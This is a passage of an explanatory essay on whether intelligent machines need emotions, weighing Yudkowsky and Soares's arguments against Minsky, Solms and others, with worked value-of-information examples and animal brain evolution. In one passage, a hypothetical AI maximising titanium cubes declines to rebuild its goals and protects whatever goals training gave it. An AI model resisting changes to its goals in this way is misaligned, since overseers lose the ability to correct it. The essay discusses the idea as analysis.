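# Whether Intelligent Machines Need Emotions, and Whether Emotion Is the Only Known Route to High Intelligence

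## What exactly is in dispute?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophers of mind ask whether a machine could plan, learn and solve problems as well as a person, or far better, without anything like emotions. In people, emotions such as fear, anger and curiosity direct attention, influence memory and sway decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks an intelligent machine could lack emotions. Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that natural selection built emotions into people and that they are not part of the nature of the universe. An AI comes out of a different process, so it need not have the same parts. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares answer the question *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* with "Probably not." He does think machines can have emotions. In *Emotions*, Yudkowsky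 (1997) predicted that computers would have them well before they could reason like people, and that later minds might or might not have anything recognisable as emotion.

The opposing position is that emotional reactions are the only known route to high intelligence, because animals had them throughout their development from low intelligence to high. On this view, anyone who expects a machine to become highly intelligent without emotional reactions, or something that serves the same function, needs to explain how.

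These positions don't quite meet, and a person could agree with a good deal of both. It helps to pull apart four claims:

- (a) High intelligence needs the work that emotions do.
- (b) High intelligence needs human-like emotions.
- (c) High intelligence needs feeling.
- (d) Emotion is the only known route by which high intelligence has arisen.

### The terms

Scientists have no agreed definition of emotion. *Measuring Farm Animal Emotions*, a review of using sensors to read the states of livestock, lists the usual four components: physiological, behavioural, cognitive and subjective. When a dog frightens a sheep, the sheep's heart races, it bolts, it keeps track of the dog, and it presumably feels afraid. Much of the dispute about machines arises because people have different components in mind.

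A functional emotion is an internal state that changes attention, learning and choice as an emotion does, whether or not the animal or system feels anything. A feeling is the experience of an emotion, what it is like to be afraid or glad. A human-like emotion has the same causes, effects and links to other drives as it does in people. AI researchers usually mean only the functional kind. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, define their subject as building emotion states into an AI's internal representations and decisions, and add that this does not directly imply that the AI feels them as a human would. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) includes the same caveat. Researchers are already running experiments on the functional kind. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* covers an April 2026 report in which the AI company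 Anthropic looked for the causes of emotional expression inside its model Claude.

Valence is the good-or-bad value that an animal or system attaches to a situation, and it is always relative to that animal or system. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of falling oxygen in a burning building, which is bad for the person inside but not for the universe. A drive is a standing push towards some kind of outcome, such as food, warmth or company. Many drives serve homeostasis, which keeps internal conditions within the limits that life requires. For human body temperature, the target is about 36.5 to 37.5 °C.

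None of the four claims is about recognising emotions in others or displaying them, though much of the engineering is. In one experiment that Li and colleagues describe, people found an assembly robot more personable when it apologised and showed emotion, but it took significantly longer to finish the job. Although that result counts against emotional display on an assembly line, it is not evidence about whether the robot would plan better with a functional emotion behind the display.

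The remaining term is intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares define in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* by the work it does, namely predicting and steering, much as an engine is anything that turns other energy into motion, however it is built. Prediction has an objective standard. If a forecaster thinks rain is 80 percent likely, announces a probability *p*, and is scored by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, the expected score is 0.8 log *p* + 0.2 log (1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.8, so the forecaster does best by announcing the probability they believe. Steering means bringing about some outcomes rather than others. The choice of which outcomes to pursue is open, so two generals on opposite sides may be equally good at steering. Under this definition, emotion is at most one possible way of steering.

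The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa uses a different definition. In *Robot Cognition Requires Thinking and Feeling*, he doubts that "true intelligence" can exist without emotion to determine what matters personally to the agent. By true intelligence he means the kind people recognise in one another, not the kind that wins at chess or Go. He can use the word that way, but the more the definition depends on likeness to people, the closer claim (b) comes to being true by definition, and then we learn nothing from it about what a machine could or couldn't do. The prediction-and-steering definition at least leaves the claim open to evidence.

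### Fear at a cliff edge

When someone walking in fog suddenly sees that the path ends at a cliff, fear changes what they are trying to do. Avoiding a fall now matters much more to them than getting home before dark. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told the online magazine Edge that in a frightened person, the parts of the mind that select goals are biased in a particular way. The physicist Claudius Gros points out in *Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021) that fear's main effect is usually to turn thought towards the danger, rather than simply to trigger running away.

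A delivery robot takes the same path. When its software detects a drop, it slows the robot, gives the delivery schedule lower priority, points the cameras at the edge and marks the spot on the map for next time. This state does most or all of what fear does, and someone who believes that no machine could accomplish much in the world without states like it accepts claim (a).

The same person can deny that the robot needs human fear. People can be afraid of heights even when they are safe, as visitors are on the transparent platform over the Grand Canyon. The fear also develops late. According to *The role of locomotion in psychological development*, mothers report a period after crawling begins when their infants would go straight over the edge of a bed or a staircase, and wariness seems to come with experience of moving around. A designer could make the robot cautious about heights before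 its first outing, without making it afraid of a glass floor that will hold it.

The person can also deny claim (c). The description of the robot explains why it stops at the edge without mentioning what it is like to be the robot. Being the robot may feel like something, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

Anyone who accepts claim (b), that high intelligence needs human-like emotions, must also accept claim (a), that it needs the work emotions do, because human-like emotions do that work. People who think high intelligence needs feeling generally accept claim (a) too, since they usually think feeling is necessary because of the job it supposedly performs. But they needn't accept claim (b), because a mind could have feelings that no human has ever had.

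Minsky posed the classic challenge in section 16.1, *Emotion*, of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He wrote that the question is not whether intelligent machines can have emotions but "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions." People often quote this line without the argument around it, which is about goals. Any goal that persists long enough will conflict with other goals, however neutral and rational it looks. A long project therefore needs some defence against competing goals, and that defence is likely to produce what people call emotional reactions. Minsky's example is a person who wants to keep working but is falling asleep. Picturing a rival, Professor Challenger, makes the person angry, and the anger holds off sleep. Minsky saw this as no less rational than using a stick to reach something. He suspected that machines able to alter their own abilities would need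 similar complex checks and balances.

So Minsky's challenge is a version of claim (a), and he offered it as a suspicion. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, objects that the question presupposes that machines can have emotions. This objection is strong if "emotions" means feelings, but much weaker if it means states that protect one goal against another, since programmers can write those. Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2017), in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*, judged Minsky's question still open.

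### Natural selection, gradient descent and the case for feeling

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread because their bearers leave more offspring. Whatever it accumulates over generations has to fit into a genome. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, and each is one of four letters, so it carries two bits. That makes about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, to build a whole body and brain. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that selection adds a handful of bits per generation.

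Solms and colleagues use the example of a burning building to illustrate what natural selection can't do for an individual. Automatic breathing, which evolved by natural selection, keeps the blood gases in balance under ordinary conditions but fails in a smoke-filled building. The trapped animals start to behave more randomly. A few happen to do the right thing, and their descendants may inherit the tendency, but the rest die. An animal that could register how well or badly it was doing before it was too late could change course within its own lifetime, and they argue that this registering is the function of feeling. If air hunger gets worse in one corridor and eases in another, the animal takes the corridor where it eases.

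This is about as good a case as there is for claim (c), but it has a gap. The burning building example makes it very plausible that an animal benefits from a running signal of how things are going, but it doesn't show that the animal must experience the signal. Solms and colleagues add that claim more or less by definition. They count a state as a feeling if it is good or bad for the organism, differs in kind from its other needs (being badly overheated is not interchangeable with being badly short of air), and takes priority over them. They acknowledge that their philosophical assumptions are controversial. A reader who rejects the definition can still accept the entire account of what the signal does, but that account then supports only claim (a).

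Gradient descent, the process used to train today's AI systems, searches differently from natural selection. A neural network contains adjustable numbers called parameters, with billions or even trillions of them in a large language model (a network trained to predict text). During training, the network makes a prediction and a formula measures the error. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to adjust each parameter to reduce that error, changes them all slightly, and repeats the process many times. A textbook chapter from Manning explains that this method is greedy and local, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. Yudkowsky and Soares stress in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* that it amplifies whatever improves the measured score soonest, rather than what the programmers want, and that this may include drives nobody intended. Each round of training changes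 the finished network's parameters directly, without a genome in between. Natural selection has the advantage that it can try entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent tunes a structure that engineers have already fixed.

### The only known route

Nobody seems to have stated claim (d) in quite those words, though many people make a looser version of the argument. Gros comes closest. He observes that the number of emotional states rises with cognitive ability across the animal kingdom, and asks whether it is a coincidence that humans are both the most intellectual and the most emotional species. Ten years earlier, in *Emotional control*, Gros (2011) had called the mammalian brain the only existing example of an advanced cognitive system. But he uses "cognitive system" as a technical term for a general intelligence that must also keep its own body going, so a machine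 without that task doesn't qualify, however intelligent it is. He explicitly left open whether other kinds of human-level AI are possible. He does argue for claim (a), but on grounds other than history.

Claim (d) is a statement about history, and it yields claim (a) only with a further premise, roughly that every route must contain whatever the one known route contained. Someone who had only seen machines driven by animals could truthfully say that muscle was the only known source of motion, but it would not follow that every machine needs muscle. Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition* raises the same concern about evolution. It grants that the path to a technological species is narrow, but objects that one such species is too small a sample to show that its path was the only one.

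The parallel growth of emotion and intelligence doesn't supply the missing premise either, because greater intelligence could be what makes emotions richer. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, an agent that registers only its current reward has a very simple range of emotions. Memory of recent rewards widens the range, and the ability to predict future rewards widens it much further. If that is right, more intelligent animals would have richer emotions even if emotion had not contributed to their intelligence.

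Human evolution also can't settle which claim about emotion is right, because it is a single case in which several things occurred together. Our ancestors had functional emotions, human-like ones (or the beginnings of them), and very probably feelings too, so we can't tell from their history which of these mattered. Whether emotion is the "only known" route also depends on the date. Gros was writing in 2011, and whether the AI systems built since then amount to a second route is now a large part of the dispute.

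### Why the answer matters

Some people hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to feel empathy, and so would be safe to live with. Hibbard, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*, wanted engineers to give machines emotions towards people like those of a mother towards her children. If claim (b) were true, similar emotions might come automatically with high intelligence. If only claim (a) is true, a machine could have states that function like fear and curiosity but none that function like compassion. Even claim (b) would offer little reassurance. In a 2016 discussion of Yudkowsky's premise that AIs are not "automatically nice", a blogger on the economics site Econlib replied that humanity isn't automatically nice either. He meant this as a reason to worry less about AI, but it is equally a reason not to rely on human-like emotions for safety.

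Whether intelligent machines have moral status depends on claim (c). People have long denied robots the concern they give each other, mainly because they credit robots with thought but not feeling, according to *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*. If high intelligence requires feeling, denying that concern to a highly intelligent machine would be a serious mistake, and its makers would have obligations to it. Hibbard already held that people must accept responsibility for the happiness of the minds they create. Some respondents to the survey in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* asked for a robot that understands pain, its causes and its effects on different people, but never feels it. Such a robot would avoid the moral problem, but if claim (c) is true, nobody can build a highly intelligent one.

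## Why does Yudkowsky think a machine mind need not have human emotions?

Yudkowsky has written about machine emotions since 1997, and his reasoning has changed considerably. He predicted emotional computers in *Emotions: The Easy Part*, which he posted on 12 August 1997 to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. He argued that emotion would be easier to program than sophisticated general reasoning because it evolved first. Dogs have emotions, but only humans have that kind of reasoning. He wasn't sure whether a programmer could leave the emotions out of a more intelligent machine. They might be simple enough to separate from the rest of the mind, or they might coordinate all of it.

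The claim that emotion is the only known route to high intelligence rests on the same order of events, but within four years Yudkowsky was drawing a very different lesson from that order. On his website, he now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That includes both the post and *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length work from June 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* is still relevant here because he and Soares made its main arguments about emotion again in 2025.

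### A punch on the nose

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) imagined someone punching an AI on the nose. A person's adrenaline would surge and their hands would form fists before any conscious thought. A young AI has no such automatic response. It registers that something bad has happened and looks for a way to prevent a repeat, and its first idea may be to stand somewhere else. If it knows a little about people, it works out that the punch was deliberate and that the attacker would follow it to the new spot, so it considers the attacker's motives. Hitting back makes sense only once the AI understands that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even then, it has to weigh that benefit against how onlookers would react to seeing a machine hit a human.

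People skip this reasoning because they have an instinct to retaliate. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why evolution supplied an instinct rather than an understanding. First, retaliation evolved long before general intelligence, when animals could not yet reason about it. Second, neurons take only around 200 steps a second, so a person in a fight has no time for a chain of reasoning and needs a ready-made response. Yudkowsky pictured an AI with 32 processors, each taking two billion steps a second, which could repeat a familiar line of reasoning almost instantly. Giving itself an instinct might save it a millisecond, but it would then also hit back when that harmed its own goals. He concluded that it would almost certainly keep using the reasoning.

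The hardware in this example is dated. Modern neural networks do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel but work through long problems step by step and comparatively slowly, so a ready-made response would save them more than a millisecond. The point about the drawback of instincts has held up better. An instinct fires whether or not it suits the circumstances, and a mind that can assess the circumstances in time has less use for one.

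Yudkowsky made the same argument about pain. Human pain makes a person less likely to repeat a mistake, signals damage, and draws their attention away from what they were doing. A distracted AI that slips on a banana peel while crossing a room can work out that distraction caused the fall, then give more weight to the processes that favoured looking at the floor and less to those that drew its attention elsewhere. If it has broken a toe, it can keep weight off the toe because a worse break would stop it crossing other rooms. It could also do things that pain can't, such as improving a method that failed but nearly worked. He argued that evolution favours what is easy to evolve as well as what works, and that animals had an automatic pain system long before any of them could reason about their mistakes.

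### Agent Smith's disgust

In a December 2005 lecture that became the 2006 article quoted in the first section, Yudkowsky explained why complex adaptations don't arise by luck. If an adaptation needs six genes working together, and a tenth of the population carries each one independently, only one individual in a million has all six. Such adaptations instead evolve one piece at a time, with each piece becoming nearly universal before another comes to depend on it. Human emotions took millions of generations to evolve. An AI has no such history, although selecting AIs for survival might start one.

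Yudkowsky (2006) used Agent Smith, a computer program in the film *The Matrix*, to show how easily people assume that a machine mind would have human emotions. Smith interrogates the hero coolly until, under stress, he pours out his disgust with humanity, and his face takes on the expression that people everywhere use for disgust. The film-makers gave a program both a human emotion and the human habit of holding it in. People make this mistake easily because emotions seem simple to those who have them. "Thor is angry" is a much shorter explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but a mind capable of anger is enormously more complicated than the equations.

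A hug from a loved one feels pleasant because of where certain nerve fibres lead. Natural selection determined that wiring in people, but Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out that an AI's programmer must decide which emotions it will have, what triggers them and how long they last. The programmer could also build a mind with no pleasure or pain at all. Hibbard, with whom Yudkowsky argued that year, hoped to make machines safe by choosing their emotions well. Yudkowsky focused on what could go wrong, and asked whether it would be a sin to create a mind that feels a hug as pain.

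Programmers no longer make most of these choices, because gradient descent shapes a modern AI's internal states. The one-in-a-million calculation is also weaker for a network trained on human writing, which is full of the effects of human emotion, so the network doesn't have to arrive at them by chance. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were instead arguing that a mind can be effective in an enormous number of ways and that training is very unlikely to find the human one.

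### The argument in its present form

They make the case most fully in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It comes down to four steps:

1. An emotion does a job. Curiosity, for example, gets animals to investigate things that may turn out to matter.
2. It is possible to describe the job without mentioning the emotion.
3. Other mechanisms can do the same job.
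4. A mind that already does the job some other way has no reason to add the emotion.

Soares had already made the underlying argument in 2023 in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. An AI fetching coffee has to avoid trucks because it can't deliver the coffee if one hits it. That reason is enough for it to reject any plan that involves stepping in front of a truck, without a survival instinct or a fear of death. The AI also has to notice surprises and keep working at them until it can explain them, but that doesn't mean it has a drive to investigate, let alone that it values discovery for its own sake.

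Yudkowsky and Soares describe a raccoon fiddling with a sealed container in the rubbish. Someone watching sees that the animal is curious and warms to it. People enjoy following their curiosity, approve of that enjoyment, and feel fond of curiosity when they see it elsewhere. These responses come together in people, but each requires machinery beyond whatever keeps the raccoon fiddling. An AI could therefore keep investigating containers without having any of these responses.

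### Curiosity and the two levers

The technical name for the useful part of curiosity is value of information, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn a fact first. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) credits the decision analyst Ronald Howard with first quantifying it.

Suppose an agent has *N* pulls left to divide between two levers. It knows that the left lever pays 5 a pull. The right lever either always pays 10 (probability 0.3) or always pays 0 (probability 0.7), and the agent doesn't know which. If it never touches the right lever, it collects 5*N*. If it tries the right lever first, there is a 0.3 chance that it finds a payout of 10 and stays there, collecting 10*N*. There is a 0.7 chance that it gets nothing for that pull and returns to the left lever for the other *N* − 1. The expected total is

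0.3 × 10*N* + 0.7 × 5(*N* − 1) = 6.5*N* − 3.5.

With two pulls left, trying the right lever is worth 9.5 and leaving it alone is worth 10. With three pulls left, the values are 16 and 15, and with a hundred they are 646.5 and 500. So exploring is better when three or more pulls are left.

The calculation also separates the value of the information from the expected loss in getting it. If the agent were told which kind of lever the right one was, it could expect 6.5*N* in total, so the information is worth 1.5*N*. Pulling the lever gives the agent the same information at an expected loss of 3.5, because there is a 0.7 chance of missing out on 5. An animal that considered only the next reward would never try the right lever, because the first pull yields 3 on average and the left lever yields 5. Curiosity gets the animal to pull it anyway, while an agent that can do the calculation doesn't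 need curiosity to do so.

*A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) presents a psychological model that supports a similar point with many options at once. An agent faces a set of things, each of which gives a reward if the agent responds correctly. Each has a probability *p* of turning up next, and the agent's confidence about it is 1 − e^(−*h*), where *h* grows as the agent explores it. The agent's chance of responding correctly to whatever comes next is the sum of probability times confidence over all the things. Exploring one thing a little more raises that chance at a rate of *p* × e^(−*h*). This rate is about 0.02 for something common and familiar (*p* = 0.4, *h* = 3) and 0.05 for something rare but wholly unfamiliar (*p* = 0.05, *h* = 0). The agent should therefore explore the unfamiliar thing, as a curious person would, and again the model includes no pleasure in finding out.

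An agent can also want information that isn't useful. Suppose a third lever pays some unknown amount between 0 and 4. The agent could learn a lot about it, but nothing that would change its choice, so the value of the information is zero. A curious person might still pull it to find out. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) works out exactly when, in search problems, seeking the most information leads to the same choice as seeking the best decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think human curiosity often seeks information that isn't useful. People spend hours on useless puzzle games, and students who enjoy stories about Thor are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which has far more practical value.

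One objection is that some discoveries have a value nobody could have calculated beforehand, as when someone notices an odd patch of soil, digs for no particular reason, and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's hunches about what to investigate already reflect experience. A strange squawk from the bathroom makes people very curious, discoloured soil makes them slightly curious, and finding their hand still attached in the morning doesn't interest them. Evolution tuned those hunches over a great many lives. A machine could look at past cases in which idle investigation proved useful, adopt a policy of always checking squawks and checking soil when that takes little effort, and revise the policy as results came in. This seems right, although the machine would need records of such cases or some experience of its own to generalise from.

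### Boredom and an endless cheesecake

An agent has to divide its time between trying new options, which may be better, and using the best one it has found. The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* proposes that boredom is a signal for managing this exploration-exploitation trade-off, and that this may be why activities have come to feel unpleasant when they stop yielding information.

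The lever agent handles the trade-off without any such signal. If the right lever turns out to yield 10, the agent pulls it for the rest of its time. A bored person would eventually go back to the left lever and lose 5 with every pull.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the example to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into cheesecake made from the best recipe it had found, and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this unbearably dull, but it wouldn't care.

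The strategy is best only because a cheesecake's tastiness is assumed to stay the same once the eater has learned it. If levers sometimes changed their payouts, a good agent would occasionally recheck the others, and would look more like a bored person. So a machine in a changing world needs something that serves the function of boredom, but it doesn't need the human version, which is oddly selective. According to MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, a summary of an essay that Yudkowsky published in January 2009, people don't want to tire of breathing or thinking, but do want to tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the pixels change shade.

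### Pleasure, pain and titanium cubes

According to the 2025 essay, pain probably began as a thermostat-like reflex that pulled a limb away from whatever was damaging it. Later animals acquired a central signal meaning roughly "don't do that again", connected to the body's sensors for heat and cold. In humans the signal became tied to prediction, so that even thinking of a harmful act feels bad. Yudkowsky and Soares link this account to the idea of a human brain built on top of a mammalian one and a reptilian one. They admit that the idea is old-fashioned, and neuroscientists have largely abandoned it because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three supposed layers. But the argument depends only on evolution having built pain up in stages from simple parts.

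For contrast, they sketch a mind that works by prediction and planning alone. It wants 200 different things, none of them human, such as an alien kind of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. It combines these wants into a single score and chooses the action it expects to score highest. If an action does worse than expected, the mind corrects its prediction, which changes its plans, and a painful feeling would add nothing to this process.

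Someone might try to talk such a mind into becoming happy by describing how good it would feel. To explain why this would fail, Yudkowsky uses a simpler example with one want instead of 200, an AI that cares only about filling the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI considers rebuilding itself to seek happiness, and correctly predicts that its future self would be glad of the change and never want to go back. It also predicts that this future self would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes, so it declines. For the same reason, a person would refuse a pill that made them care only about titanium cubes, even though they would be delighted with the result afterwards. *Creating Friendly AI* already contained the core of this argument, that an AI that foresaw its own goal system breaking down into pure pleasure would judge that future by its present goals and see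 a malfunction.

Yudkowsky applies the same argument to curiosity. An AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would have as little reason to take a pill for enjoying discovery as a driver would to take one for enjoying opening car doors. Drivers open car doors to get somewhere, and one who loved opening them for its own sake might never reach their destination. Similarly, a chess player who became fond of their pawns would probably play worse.

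The reasoning is sound for a mind whose goals are settled and don't include the emotion. But if minds protect the goals they have, an AI that came out of training with a love of discovery for its own sake would protect that too, so the goals it starts with are very important. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might well replace it with something more efficient, because wasting less helps with nearly any goal. In a footnote, they make the necessary exception for an AI that prefers to do the work in an emotional way. The titanium cubes example therefore shows why a mind wouldn't add human emotions later, but not that training would leave them out.

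### Robot arms and chess programs

In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another essay on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two mistakes about machine minds. Anthropomorphism is treating a machine as if it were human, on the assumption that anything that works as a mind must be human-like. Mechanomorphism is treating it as a stereotypical machine, on the assumption that anything so unlike a human can't really work as a mind. The machines in *The Matrix* reflect both mistakes, since they are too cold and logical for emotion and yet find human emotion disgusting. Yudkowsky and Soares reject such arguments even when they support their own fears. Many people imagine AIs turning on humanity in revenge for unpaid labour, but an AI would need machinery to feel resentment, just as it would to feel affection.

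Their stock comparison is between a human arm, which stops working without blood, and a robot arm, which works well with none. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* adds that submarines cross the sea without swimming as people do. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare* gives similar examples from biology. Fireflies make light with their own chemistry, while deep-sea anglerfish house glowing bacteria. Mammals grind food with teeth, while birds use swallowed stones.

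In 1989 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, said a machine would never beat him, because he thought winning took intuition and imagination. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue startled him by giving up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move." Kasparov won that match but lost the rematch a year later. Deep Blue had only a simple way of judging a position, and found such moves by searching through vast numbers of continuations. A rising human player who suddenly lost their love of the game and their wish to prove themselves would be crippled, but Deep Blue had neither motive. Yudkowsky and Soares say we can be sure of this because its programmers understood all of its code.

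Stockfish, one of the strongest current chess programs, works a little more as Kasparov expected. It combines search with a neural network that evaluates positions without looking ahead, and it plays worse if either is missing. Kasparov was therefore right that something like intuition helps, but wrong to think that a machine couldn't find the moves without it. Even this kind of evaluation doesn't bring enthusiasm with it, and Stockfish hasn't needed a capacity for joy to win.

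*Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical* argues that a machine without human emotions need not be cold and rigid. Deep Blue's moves, for example, weren't limited to those a person would call logical. An AI without a human sense of humour might have strange priorities that no human would recognise as humour.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument from emotion to feeling, which is claim (c) from the first section. Sneezing has a distinctive feel, but a body without a brain could sneeze and feel nothing if it received the right nerve signals. They suspect that thinking is similar, and that the machinery that solves a problem is separate from the machinery that makes solving it feel like something. They also cite AIXI, a one-line equation for an ideal reasoner that could in theory master an enormous range of problems without doing anything conscious at any step. They offer all this as their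 best guess and say their book doesn't depend on it. AIXI is weak support because it would need infinite computing power, which leaves open whether feeling is one of the ways limited minds make do with less.

Chess is open to a related objection, because it is a narrow task and the people who write chess programs have already done much of what emotions might do elsewhere. They give the program a single goal, the rules never change, both players can see every piece, and a clock limits how long anyone can think. An animal in a forest has to weigh hunger against danger, decide which noises deserve attention and judge when to give up on a plan. Deep Blue shows that superhuman skill at one demanding task doesn't require passion, but not that a mind could pursue many goals in an open world without anything that works like an emotion. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lesson to extend beyond chess.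 In their answer about human-like emotions, they predict that AIs will act as if they want things simply because acting that way helps them win, but chess alone can't confirm this.

Even so, game programs have to select which lines of play to examine, because they can't examine them all. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* describes earlier work on Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores possible continuations by simulating them. Researchers changed the method so that, at the first move, the program examined whichever option had the highest value of information. This simple change improved its performance significantly. Here a calculation directed attention, a job that Yudkowsky's opponents often credit to emotion, although the program still had only one goal.

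### When the sum costs too much

The lever example was easy because one pull settled everything. A doctor choosing among ten medical tests could order them in more than 3.6 million ways, and each result may change which test is worth doing next. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, explain that an exact calculation requires considering every possible sequence of observations. In practice, analysts avoided this by assuming that only one more test would follow. This shortcut can fail badly when two tests could change the treatment only together. The calculation then gives each test a value of zero, so the doctor orders neither.

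Deciding what to think about has the same problem, because deciding also takes thought. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast for any real computer.

Yudkowsky and Soares call value of information "the most efficient way to do the work" that curiosity does. Probably the most serious objection to the argument as they present it is that, for a mind with limited time, the full calculation is often the least efficient way, or impossible. Such a mind might use emotions instead, since a pang of curiosity takes almost no effort and is right often enough.

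The reply is that a machine can also use shortcuts, and can learn them. Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, studied an agent that has to decide which measurements to take before it acts. A crude estimate of the value of information was often enough, and saved a great deal of computation with little loss of reward. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes a method for estimating the value of more thinking. This value must lie between the benefit of one more step and the benefit of knowing everything relevant, both of which are easier to work out. The method bases its estimate on such quantities and learns from practice how much weight to give each. Yudkowsky and Soares also say in a footnote that a mind with the general concept could reason about how likely information is to be useful, instead of summing over every possible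 answer.

The two positions are much closer if a machine can learn shortcuts. A trained tendency to turn towards unfamiliar things before any calculation would count as a functional emotion, and the titanium-cube maximiser would have good reason to adopt one if it led to more cubes. But the maximiser would keep the tendency only as a tool and drop it if it stopped helping it make cubes, whereas people go on valuing discovery when it has no further use.

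A commenter on Soares's essay asked how a mind could become capable enough to plan its way to curious behaviour, as a superintelligence might. A beginner has no record of past discoveries to generalise from and can't yet plan well. A built-in drive towards novelty would help it learn before it understood why learning was useful. On this view, machines might need curiosity early on even if they could discard it later, which is much more plausible than the claim that they always need it.

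The writer Gwern gives the fullest answer in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He thinks curiosity is useful only when the environment is unpredictable but learnable, and the learner can remember what it finds and lives long enough to use it. Each animal has to learn for itself, because a kitten can't inherit its mother's hunting experience, but robots can copy what they learn to each other. Suppose a thousand identical robots take turns at the two levers, with one pull each. A robot on its own should never try the right lever, since its single pull would be worth 3 on average instead of 5. If the robots share what they learn, the first one should try it, because the result can guide the other 999 pulls. The group can then expect a total of 6,496.5 instead of 5,000, and only one robot has to explore.

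Gwern lists other substitutes. An AI can learn from recordings of people who have already done the exploring, practise in simulation, or act at random some of the time, which he says works surprisingly well. But if a reward lies at the end of 20 correct moves in a row, with four options at each, an agent acting at random would reach it about once in a trillion attempts. Such an agent needs something else to guide it, and if it has no recordings to learn from, a built-in preference for novelty is an obvious candidate. So the commenter's argument holds for a learner that starts with nothing and is on its own, but it is much weaker for one that starts with a large part of what humans have written down, as language models do.

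Yudkowsky and Soares use "value of information" to describe a role that many kinds of reasoning could fill. They say that whatever first drives AIs to investigate will probably be neither human curiosity nor a pure calculation of that value. In their footnotes, they accept that AIs can have messy, conflicting goals. An AI rewarded early in training for exploring at random, for example, might develop its own instincts and desires about what is worth finding out. They insist only that it wouldn't be messy in the same ways as a human.

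This argument is stronger for human curiosity as a whole than for the basic drive within it. Human curiosity has so many separate parts, including pleasure and self-approval, that a different process would be unlikely to reproduce it. A bare pull towards things that are surprising and learnable is more likely to recur, because any learner with limited time faces much the same problem. The argument's own biological examples suggest this. Bats and birds evolved wings from different parts of the forelimb, and their wings are easy to tell apart, but both are recognisably wings because both have to work in air.

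Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI could acquire something closer to human emotion by learning to predict what people write, which may require internal machinery that mimics parts of how people feel. The AI might find this machinery useful for other purposes and end up "with feelings of its own." They consider that unlikely, and suspect that a sufficiently capable AI would eventually find more efficient ways to do the same work.

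## Does the evolution of animals show that emotion is the only route to high intelligence?

The claim that emotion is the only known route to high intelligence is about the history of animals, so its best support should come from biology. Showing that intelligent animals have emotions isn't enough, because they also have other traits, such as livers, that don't explain their intelligence. The case is much stronger if each advance in intelligence used emotion, because the later abilities might then have been useless without it.

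### From worms to people

Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who also publishes research on brain evolution, tells a story of this kind in his 2023 book *A Brief History of Intelligence*. His earlier paper *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) presents a scientific version. He proposes that our ancestors' brains changed in five main steps, each possible only because of the one before. He calls this a simplified model, and many of its claims about particular brain regions are his own hypotheses.

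The first brains probably belonged to worm-like animals the size of a grain of rice, which lived around 600 million years ago. They were early bilaterians, the group of animals with a left and a right side that now includes insects, octopuses and people. Such a worm could find food just by sorting what it sensed into good and bad. It kept going while a food smell grew stronger and turned when the smell grew weaker. Single-celled organisms steer like this too, but a nervous system let the worm weigh one thing against another. The nematode *C. elegans*, a living worm used as a stand-in for these ancestors, may cross a copper barrier it would normally avoid if the food on the other side smells strong enough. In *What Brains of the Past Teach Us*, Bennett traces emotional states back to this sorting into good and bad. He proposes that food made the early worms release the brain chemical dopamine,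 which lingered after the smell had gone and kept them searching nearby. A state that outlasts its cause and changes what the animal does next is close to a functional emotion.

Early vertebrates added learning by trial and error. A fish could learn which actions tended to bring later rewards, and could also learn when something it expected, such as a shock, didn't happen. On Bennett's account, the old good-or-bad neurons supplied the teaching signal, and dopamine came to track the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got.

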